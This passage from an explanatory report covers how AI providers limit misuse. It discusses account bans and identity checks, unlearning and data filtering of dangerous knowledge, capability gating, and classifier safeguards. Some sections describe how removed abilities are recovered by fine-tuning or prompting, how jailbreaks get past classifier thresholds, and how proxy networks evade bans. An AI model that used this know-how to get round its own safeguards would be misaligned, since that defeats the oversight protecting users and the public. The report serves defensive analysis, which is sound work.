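| The provider adds an independent test | 980 of 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 2% |
| The added test repeats half the original mistakes | 980 of 1,000 | 5,000 | 16% | 2% |
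| Targets hold 24,000 accounts | 23,760 of 24,000 | 9,976 | 70% | 1% |

The added test in the table catches 99% of targets, and in the independent case it wrongly flags 1% of other people. That is ten times as many as the original test flags, but the combination works very well because few innocent accounts fail both tests. Independence is hard to achieve in practice. If the original test flags foreign connections and the added one flags shared addresses, a traveler on a hotel network may fail both.

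The last row shows why Anthropic had a better chance against the three labs than it would have had against one person with one account. A target that opens thousands of accounts makes up a larger share of all accounts, and because its accounts resemble each other, the provider has more evidence about each one.

Banned customers can usually appeal, and a provider can learn something about its mistakes by counting successful appeals, but the count can be very misleading. In the original example, suppose 5% of the 9,999 innocent customers appeal and the provider reinstates half of those who do. It would restore about 250 accounts and could report that it had overturned only 2.3% of its bans, although 91% of them were wrong. Many people will move to a competitor instead of appealing, particularly if they had a free account. To estimate its errors properly, a provider would have to investigate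 a random sample of banned accounts, whether or not the owners complained.

### One customer, many users

An account may belong to a company whose app has fifty thousand users, rather than to a single user as assumed so far. If one of those users is a target, the provider can close the company's account, which cuts off everyone, or ask the company to find and ban that person.

As a middle course, the app company can attach a code to each person's requests. The provider can then refuse requests with one person's code without learning that person's name, and everyone else can keep using the app. This works only if the app company is honest, because a company that wanted to protect someone could issue them a new code each time the provider blocked the old one.

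Some resellers exist to hide who their users are. Anthropic says the Chinese labs reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts on its own API and on other companies' clouds. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic closes the whole network, those customers lose access too, even though they had no part in the distillation. Some of them may have known, however, that they were buying from an unauthorized seller.

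Legitimate resellers are a different problem, because the provider may object to the reseller but not to its customers. OpenAI had this problem with Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI models from several developers. On August 14, 2026, SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cut-off date of November 12.

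OpenAI's reason, like Anthropic's for its rule about Chinese companies, was who owned the customer. OpenAI praised Cursor's team but said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI acknowledged that the developers who used its models in Cursor would be most affected, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching cloud services did not help those developers, because the rules only protect customers who choose to leave a provider.

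Developers could still have done much of what they did before the planned cut-off. They could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paid OpenAI directly for chat and agents inside the editor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists the features that would not have worked this way, including automatic code completion and agents that run in the cloud. Developers could also have installed OpenAI's own coding extension in Cursor or switched to another company's model.

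With direct accounts, OpenAI could have seen each developer as a separate customer and kept serving them after dropping SpaceX. But this might not have solved OpenAI's problem with SpaceX, because OpenAI's answers would still have appeared in a program that SpaceX owned.

The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. Truell had a reason to make the loss look small, and a share of traffic doesn't measure how many people depend on a model. If many developers used OpenAI's models occasionally, for problems other models failed to solve, far more than 5% of them might have noticed the change.

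Cursor's users never lost the OpenAI models they already had. On November 12, OpenAI extended access with no new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models there and adds the more capable Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI had refused to supply new models under the old contract, so the developers' loss seems to have been a delay of up to three months in getting those models through Cursor.

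The new agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but neither company has described them. If they work, OpenAI has dealt with its concern about SpaceX with almost no disruption to developers. Eleven weeks' notice gave the companies time to negotiate, which Anthropic did not have in June. But OpenAI may also have changed its mind for commercial reasons. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed suggestion that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public.

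### Should providers check everyone's identity?

An AI provider could adopt the Know-Your-Customer checks that banks use and ask each user for a passport or driving license. Some rules and proposals apply such checks to customers of data centers.

The best argument for identity checks is that they make a ban harder to escape. With a passport check, a banned user who could otherwise open another account in a minute with a new email address would need another passport. Checks could also reduce spillover. A provider that knows its users can remove one person from a company account without closing it, and vet people in advance for access to more dangerous abilities.

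Identity checks are most effective against targets that need many accounts. If a stolen identity cost $30, a price invented for illustration, a proxy network would have to spend $600,000 to open 20,000 accounts, and more to replace each batch the provider found. A criminal who needs one account would pay only $30. Hackers can already buy American identities, as Cynthia Kaiser warned, so a serious attacker would probably treat the check as a small expense. The provider might then ban the person whose identity was stolen instead of the attacker.

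Privacy is a serious objection to universal identity checks, because a provider that holds both passports and conversations can connect a named person to questions about an illness, a divorce or a plan to report an employer. A hacker could steal those records, and a government could demand them. Universal checks would also end anonymous accounts, which are especially valuable to journalists and dissidents.

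The provider could hire an outside firm to check the document and report only that the user had passed. It could also ask the firm to give each person the same code every time they return, so that the provider can recognize someone it has banned without learning their name. Both methods reduce what the provider knows, but the firm still handles the documents, and users have to trust it to delete them.

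Universal checks would also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no passport or driving license, and refugees may have had to leave their documents behind. Checking software may also fail to read a valid document from a country whose documents it rarely processes. Some of these people may already be affected by blocks on shared addresses, because both problems are worse in countries that digital services were not designed for.

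A provider can avoid much of this by checking only the accounts that its tests flag. In the earlier example, it would ask the owners of 10,989 accounts for identification instead of asking all 10 million users or banning the flagged accounts outright. Suppose 5% of the innocent owners cannot or will not comply, and 30% of the flagged targets pass with a purchased identity. The provider would then cut off 693 targets and about 500 other people, so 58% of its bans would be correct instead of 9%. But leakage would rise from 1% to about 31%, because 297 targets would pass the identity check, in addition to the 10 that the tests missed.

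For spam or ordinary fraud, that trade-off is probably worthwhile because about 9,500 innocent customers keep their accounts. If the targets might be preparing a serious cyberattack, the provider could suspend all the flagged accounts before checking them. Innocent customers would lose access for hours or days until they passed the check, and purchased identities would still pass it.

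## Can a dangerous ability be removed from a model without damaging its other uses?

A provider that cannot find the target's accounts can instead try to remove from the model the ability that the target wants. This doesn't require identifying anyone, but it affects every customer, because they all use the same weights. Capability removal can therefore single out a subject, such as virology, but not a particular party. If Anthropic had removed Mythos 5's skill at finding software flaws in June 2026, the defenders in Project Glasswing would have lost it along with any attackers.

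Recent tests suggest that removal harms legitimate users much more than the usual scores indicate. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) examined unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it can no longer answer questions on a dangerous subject. The researchers tested five unlearning methods on two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, by asking harmless expert questions on topics close to the dangerous ones. After unlearning with a well-known method called RMU, Zephyr-7B lost only about 1 point on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, but its score on the harmless biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. Scores on the harmless questions fell by at least 20 points in all 20 combinations of method, model and subject tested.

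The exact size of these losses is uncertain. An AI model wrote the harmless questions, and only 100 covered each subject. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only AI models checked the biology ones. The original models answered nearly all the harmless questions correctly and far fewer of the dangerous ones, so the harmless questions were probably easier. Still, the sampling error on 100 questions is about 10 points, which is much too small to explain a 51-point fall.

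### Why harmless knowledge goes too

Researchers use the word "entanglement" for the overlap between the knowledge a developer wants to remove and the knowledge it wants to keep. Part of this overlap comes from the subject itself. A vaccine designer needs to know which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, and so does someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. To judge how urgently to fix a flaw, a security engineer has to understand how an attacker could exploit it. If a legitimate user and a malicious one need the same fact, no training method can remove it for only the malicious user.

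Dangerous and harmless abilities also overlap inside the model, because the same weights contribute to answers on many topics. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless tasks share vocabulary, sentence patterns and reasoning. Adjusting the weights to spoil dangerous answers therefore spoils some harmless ones too. Better methods could in principle reduce this damage.

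*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this explanation by varying how entangled the model's representations are while keeping the data and the unlearning method the same. Unlearning caused more collateral damage when the representations were more entangled. However, the training that changed the entanglement may also have changed other properties of the model.

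### Unlearning a finished model

Most work on unlearning dangerous knowledge builds on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker would need but safe enough to publish. A developer tries to lower a model's WMDP score without lowering its scores on other tests.

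The same paper introduced an unlearning method that works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains another copy in three steps:

1. It gives the frozen model two prompts, such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives a direction, *h*, that represents a lack of expertise.
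2. On dangerous text, it trains the new copy to produce the original activations shifted in the direction *h*.
3. On ordinary text, it trains the new copy to produce the same activations as before.

The training objective, which the developer tries to make as small as possible, adds the errors from steps 2 and 3:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

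Here *M* and *M*₀ are the activations of the new and the frozen copy, *x_f* is dangerous text and *x_r* is ordinary text. The constant *c* sets how far to shift the activations, and α sets the weight on preserving everything else. Li and colleagues first called this method CUT. RMU, the version that later studies usually test, pushes the activations on dangerous text toward random values instead of a novice's activations.

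The 2024 results showed the same pattern that Diamant and colleagues found two years later. All scores below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before and after | Yi-34B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology (WMDP) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| Dangerous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
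| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |

Both models ended up scoring about the same as guessing in virology. A fall from 52% to 23% is therefore a loss of all the virology knowledge this test can measure, not half of it.

Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the third step, to protect the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects. General Wikipedia articles worked better, because the model relearned some of the dangerous material from texts too close to it. This is a serious problem for unlearning, since the texts best suited to preserving the knowledge a virologist needs are also the most likely to restore what the developer removed.

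Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They were more hopeful about biology, where they thought a developer could remove some mostly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programs, with little harm to defenders. That may be true of history, but their own test scores show that the method also reduced the model's knowledge of virology.

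Gentler unlearning tends to remove less of the dangerous knowledge. In the tests by Diamant and colleagues, a method called NPO did the least damage of the 20 combinations. It lowered Llama-3-8B's score on harmless cybersecurity questions from 97% to 77%, but its score on dangerous ones fell only from 44% to 36%. *SHRED* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for its own method, which lowered the score on dangerous cybersecurity questions by only 3 to 5 points. Stronger settings lowered it further, but the model's MMLU score collapsed.

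### How an average hides the loss

Suppose virology makes up 2% of the questions on an exam, and unlearning lowers a model's virology score by 20 points without affecting any other subject. The overall score falls by 0.4 points (2% of 20), which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

A virologist would notice the drop, though. If 80% of her questions are about virology, the model's average on her questions falls by 16 points. The exam weights each subject by its share of the exam questions, which can differ from how often a particular user asks about it.

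If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, the 29.5-point fall in Zephyr-7B's virology score would have lowered its overall score by about half a point.

Separate scores for each subject help, but they can still be broad enough to hide damage. In the Zephyr-7B test with RMU, the score on high-school and college biology fell by only 3 points, while the score on the closest harmless questions fell by 51. *PreUnlearn* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the damage at several distances from the removed knowledge, starting in the same field and moving to more distant ones. It also tries to predict the damage before unlearning begins, so that a developer can avoid the riskiest attempts.

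### Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This O'Brien is Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI, not the O'Brien of the 2023 list of measures.

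The filter flagged every document containing at least two technical terms from a list that another AI model had drawn from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, a milder version used a classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove, and this reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5%.

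The filtered models did no better than guessing on dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles activations on harmful text. The filtered models showed no decline in common-sense reasoning, reading or the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology.

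These results barely measure the effect on people whose work is closest to the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap too much with WMDP. In the 2024 tests, both models lost far more in virology than in college biology.

They also found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Part of the earlier fall in Zephyr-7B's score, from 66% to 29%, may therefore have come from losing the ability to spot such clues rather than from losing facts. For their own tests, they dropped questions that other AI models could answer from the answer choices alone.

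Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. This is the base-rate problem again, since dangerous documents are rare among the hundreds of millions being filtered.

A virologist can make up for some of the missing knowledge by pasting a research paper into the prompt. The filtered models answered questions on dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The target can also supply papers this way, so the models' ability to use them reduces spillover but increases leakage. The leakage matters most when the target can easily find the right papers.

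Filtering training data is too slow for an emergency, because the developer has to choose the subject before training and then train the whole model. Removing another subject later would mean retraining from scratch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model. Correcting a filter that removed too much is easier. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, though an outsider would still find this quite expensive.

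### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Gradient routing lets the model learn the dangerous material but controls where in the model it is stored. For each piece of text, ordinary training calculates how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions, then adjusts all the weights. The calculated changes are called the gradient. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies each change by a number that depends on the text, usually 1 to allow the change or 0 to block it. A developer can use this to direct all learning about one subject into a small group of weights and delete those weights later.

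Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserved some weights in every layer for the subject they wanted to remove, and treated each text according to its label:

- For text labeled as the unwanted subject, the model uses all its weights, but training changes only the reserved ones. In symbols, the gradient (∇reserved, ∇other) becomes (∇reserved, 0).
- For text labeled as something else, training sets the reserved weights to zero and changes the others, so the model learns to work without the reserved part.
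- For text with an uncertain label, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Researchers tested masking on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, from which they wanted to remove biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out the articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. They measured how well each model predicted text on different subjects. At any given level of general knowledge, or of knowledge in neighboring subjects, the model with masking was worse at biology than both filtered models. The main drawback was that training took about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

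Masking has an advantage over filtering when labels are wrong. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it like any other. With masking, the reserved weights already help to predict biology, and Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed those weights. They trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When some of the Spanish text had no label, masking removed the language more thoroughly than filtering, though the model's English was slightly worse.

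It is still unclear how well this would work in a commercial model. The Wikipedia model was tiny by current standards, and it lost all its knowledge of biology. Nobody would want to remove a whole subject in practice, and doing so is much easier than separating dangerous virology from vaccine research. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to 5 billion weights and more realistic subjects, and finds that it removes abilities about as well as filtering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reaches 32 billion weights, but it removes unwanted behavior rather than knowledge and adds new parts to an already trained model.

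*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move dangerous knowledge that a model already has into parts that can be removed. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Training on dangerous text changes only a set of removable experts, while training on general text teaches the original experts to work without them. The dangerous knowledge in the original experts should then fade. If this works in large models, a developer could wait until after the main training to choose which knowledge to isolate, and could leave the removable experts in place for approved users.

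### Getting the ability back

A removal method can badly damage a model's other uses and still fail to stop the target, because the target may be able to recover the ability.

Prompts alone can sometimes recover an ability that unlearning seemed to remove. Diamant and colleagues found that two unlearning methods, RMU and SimNPO, both reduced Llama-3-8B's score on dangerous biology to about 25%. Under the most effective attack they tried, the score rose to only 28% with RMU but to 60% with SimNPO, close to the original model's 69%. The most effective attacks usually required access to the weights, but an attack that used only conversation raised Zephyr-7B's score from 27% to 54% after unlearning with a method called ELM. Showing this model a few harmless biology questions with their answers also raised its score on harmless biology from 28% to 93%, so it must have retained most of that knowledge.

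Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of text, is a greater threat. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that it could undo their method, RMU. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on dangerous questions from 52% to 31%, but fine-tuning raised it back to 48%, even though the new training text didn't directly contain the answers. When the fine-tuned model had to answer in its own words, it still wrote mostly repetitive nonsense until the researchers changed the attack.

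The 2026 evidence is no more encouraging. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, regained 27 points with modest retraining after RMU. Some other versions recovered little, but mainly because unlearning had ruined the whole model. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduces recovery but does not eliminate it. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that no current method reliably makes a model forget if an attacker may have access to the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring back forgotten content by accident.

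Filtering and masking last longer than RMU. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text their small Wikipedia model needed to become as good at biology as a model that had never lost that ability. It needed 13 million tokens after RMU, 92 million after masking, and 85 million or 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of dangerous biology text. This seems to conflict with the smaller figures for Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, but the models differed greatly in size. Shilov and colleagues also measured how well a model predicts biology text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well it answers exam questions.

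Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, train a model on filtered data but regularly interrupt this with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore its medical knowledge as after filtering alone. The experiment shows that removal can be hard to reverse, but it doesn't show that removal can be precise, because the knowledge removed was medicine in general.

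An attacker may find data harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. A serious attacker could afford to train for much longer, but good text on a dangerous subject might cost far more to assemble. An attacker could also combine methods. None of the defenses in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the relevant facts.

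How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. The target of a ban on a hosted model can send prompts but cannot retrain the model, unless the provider sells fine-tuning. A target with its own copy can retrain it, or keep using a copy from before the removal. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can reverse unlearning at negligible cost. A virologist who uses the model through an ordinary app is unlikely to retrain it or keep an old copy. Unlearning an open-weight model may therefore hinder her for longer than it hinders the target.

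## Can one model give different users different abilities?

A developer can keep a dangerous ability in a model but give only some users access to it, which is called capability gating. A virologist at a vaccine company might get full answers, while an anonymous user gets a refusal or a weaker model. Gating works like an allowlist for a single ability, so people who aren't on the list can still use the model for other work. The provider doesn't have to identify the users it wants to block, as it would for a ban, but legitimate users have to show that they qualify.

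Developers can give users different abilities in three ways, which differ mainly in how they fail: they can put different safeguards around the same weights, give each group of users a separate model or add-on, or train the model to show a restricted ability only to users with a credential.

| Design | Where the check happens | If someone gets past the check | If the weights leak |
|---|---|---|---|
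| Different safeguards, same weights | On the provider's servers, around the model | They reach the full ability | The ability leaks and the safeguards stay behind |
| Separate models | On the servers, which choose a model for each account | They reach the restricted model | The general model reveals only what it can do itself, but the restricted one reveals everything |
| Password in the prompt | Inside the model, as it reads the prompt | They reach the full ability | Fine-tuning can bring out the ability without the password |
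| Key that rearranges the weights | Wherever someone loads the weights | They reach the full ability | The ability stayed hidden without the key in small tests |

### Separate models and add-ons

OpenAI released a separate model for security work, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI built it on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to find unknown software flaws, combine them into attacks and refuse fewer risky requests. Only defenders vetted through OpenAI's Daybreak program can use it. Releasing two models probably doesn't separate the abilities completely, because GPT-5.6 Sol must already have some of the skill that GPT-5.6-Cyber builds on. OpenAI still needs safeguards around the general model for this reason.

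Each extra model also costs money. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *SudoLM* (2024) that a developer has to train and maintain every version. An add-on is cheaper because it is a small set of extra weights that the provider loads on top of a shared model.

An add-on can supply an ability or block one, and the choice matters if the shared model leaks. In a system called AdapterSwap, each add-on holds the knowledge of one field, so a thief who takes only the shared model doesn't get that knowledge. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) instead uses add-ons that make the model refuse to use certain features, such as math or coding, for customers who haven't unlocked them. A thief who takes the shared model without these add-ons gets every feature.

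### Passwords and keys inside the model

Liu and colleagues wanted one model to serve both groups without any add-ons. Their password is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's question. They trained the model on medical questions, each with a detailed answer and a refusal. With the password, training rewarded the detailed answer, and without it, the refusal. For a question *x* and a password λ, training tries to make this quantity small:

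$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}})\big), \qquad m = \log \frac{P(\text{preferred answer, given } \lambda \text{ and } x)}{P(\text{rejected answer, given } \lambda \text{ and } x)}$$

*P* is the probability that a model gives to an answer, so *m* measures how strongly it favors the preferred answer over the rejected one. *m_new* is the value for the model in training, and *m_old* is the value for a copy from before this training. The constant β controls how far the model may move away from that copy, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. *L* falls as the model favors the preferred answer more strongly than the copy did. When a medical question comes without the password, the formula omits λ and exchanges the preferred and rejected answers.

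The medical knowledge stays in the weights with or without the password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples of the locked behavior was enough to recover it without the password. An approved user could also post the password online. A provider can prevent this by adding the password for the user after checking their account, but then the check happens on the provider's servers and the model only applies the result.

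Merely instructing a model to check a password is even less reliable. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) describes a case where OpenAI's GPT-4o refused a user who had given the correct password. That would be spillover, because the refusal would affect a user the provider had already approved.

El Feghali and colleagues replaced the password with a key that changes the model's structure. The key lists pairs of components in different layers that should trade places, affecting about 5% of the weights. Anyone can run the published weights as they are, but only someone with the key can put them in the arrangement that has the extra ability. The training has two stages:

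1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. Only the keyed arrangement trains the movable weights, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the others.
2. The developer trains the movable weights on the restricted material in the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for changing the public model's answers.

In one test, a model with 180 million weights memorized 400 invented biographies. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it. The researchers then simulated an attacker who had half the biographies and fine-tuned the public arrangement on them. After 100 passes through that half, the model couldn't recall any of the others. An attacker with a random 85% of the key did almost no better than one with 5%.

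The biographies make this an easy test, however, because one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's. Teaching a model half of a hacking course may well improve its performance on the rest. The largest model had only 650 million weights, and El Feghali and colleagues do not prove that a better attack would fail. They also found traces in the weights that partly show which components move.

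Keys could let developers publish open-weight models with fewer dangerous abilities, but a key would be hard to revoke once it had been leaked or given to a customer. The key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email, and anyone with the weights could use a leaked key permanently. The developer couldn't withdraw one customer's access without that customer's cooperation.

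A provider that keeps the weights can avoid giving out any credential. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) divided the controls of a small model into 84 parts, each with ten strength levels. The provider's servers choose a combination of levels for each user and apply it while the model runs. In principle this allows 10⁸⁴ combinations, so one customer could lose biology abilities and another cybersecurity abilities on the same weights.

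The first results are weak. Vanagas and colleagues chose settings using half of their test questions and checked them on the other half. On the new questions, the settings suppressed the dangerous subjects at most half as well, and the cybersecurity setting no longer lowered the score. Settings that seemed harmless separately could also damage ordinary answers when combined, which would affect any user barred from more than one subject.

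### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Classifiers examine requests and answers, and they block far more on Fable 5 than on Mythos 5. When the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. An honest user who triggers a false alarm therefore usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. An attacker gets the same fallback, so Anthropic has to be confident that Opus 4.8 isn't dangerous.

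Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and requests become dangerous at 70. If it blocks everything from 70 up, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 15 lets through dangerous requests with true scores of up to 85. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the same jailbreak lets through only requests with true scores of up to 55, which are still harmless. But the lower threshold also blocks honest users' harmless requests that score between 40 and 70. A universal jailbreak that lowered every score by 60 would defeat either threshold.

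Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak before launch, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, though the British AI Security Institute had made progress toward one. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026, after Amazon's report, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure resistance to new techniques. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase.

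Later figures show that the safeguards became less intrusive, but not how accurate they are. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published with that model in September, first claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Further down, it describes the same improvement as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Interventions include correct blocks as well as false alarms. Part of the drop also came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Allowing a whole category of requests reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at judging the rest.

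Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, give a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of the five-point gap may come from tasks that Anthropic means to restrict, so the gap isn't a rate of false alarms.

An average trigger rate also doesn't show which users the classifiers affect. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. But Anthropic had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions, so biologists were affected far more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks, in which a question is passed to a weaker model, by about 85% in the company's own tests. People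 asking about lab results or studying for an exam benefited most. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so a professional virologist gained little.

Users can see these fallbacks, but Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5's answers to requests about developing rival AI models worse without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who quotes the plan on his blog (Willison, 2026). After widespread criticism, Anthropic made these downgrades visible too. A hidden downgrade might slow an attacker who would otherwise try another prompt, but a wrongly flagged customer couldn't appeal and might not know anything was wrong.

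The safeguards also burden people who never trigger them. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for both models so it could look for patterns across requests. InfoQ reports that Microsoft removed Fable 5 from an internal tool because Microsoft's own rules forbid such retention.

### Who gets access to the restricted abilities

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for Mythos, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Most were American companies, including several of the largest technology firms, according to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organizations in 15 countries in June. Anthropic chose organizations where an attack could do exceptional damage, in most cases by affecting more than 100 million people. This is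 a sensible way to ration access, but it excludes small organizations almost by definition.

Smaller defenders can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which originally covered only weaker models. Its applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), describes three tiers, which also include Mythos from October.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Test attacks on systems such as power grids |
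| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| People covered | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

An individual bug hunter needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Established testing firms can qualify for the Red Team tier with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Approved users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

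OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI decides who gets in, and its help page lists criteria that include the applicant's intended use and, more vaguely, their ability to strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key or similar device to sign in. This makes it harder for an attacker to bypass the vetting by hijacking an approved account.

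Both companies also let vetted security vendors pass on the benefits to customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer might receive a suggested patch from Mythos 5 without being able to prompt the model. A hospital without its own security researchers could benefit this way. The arrangement still carries some risk, because a list of unpatched flaws in widely used open-source software would also help an attacker. Vendors therefore have to check both whose code they scan and what the model produces.

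### Does gating favor large companies and US allies?

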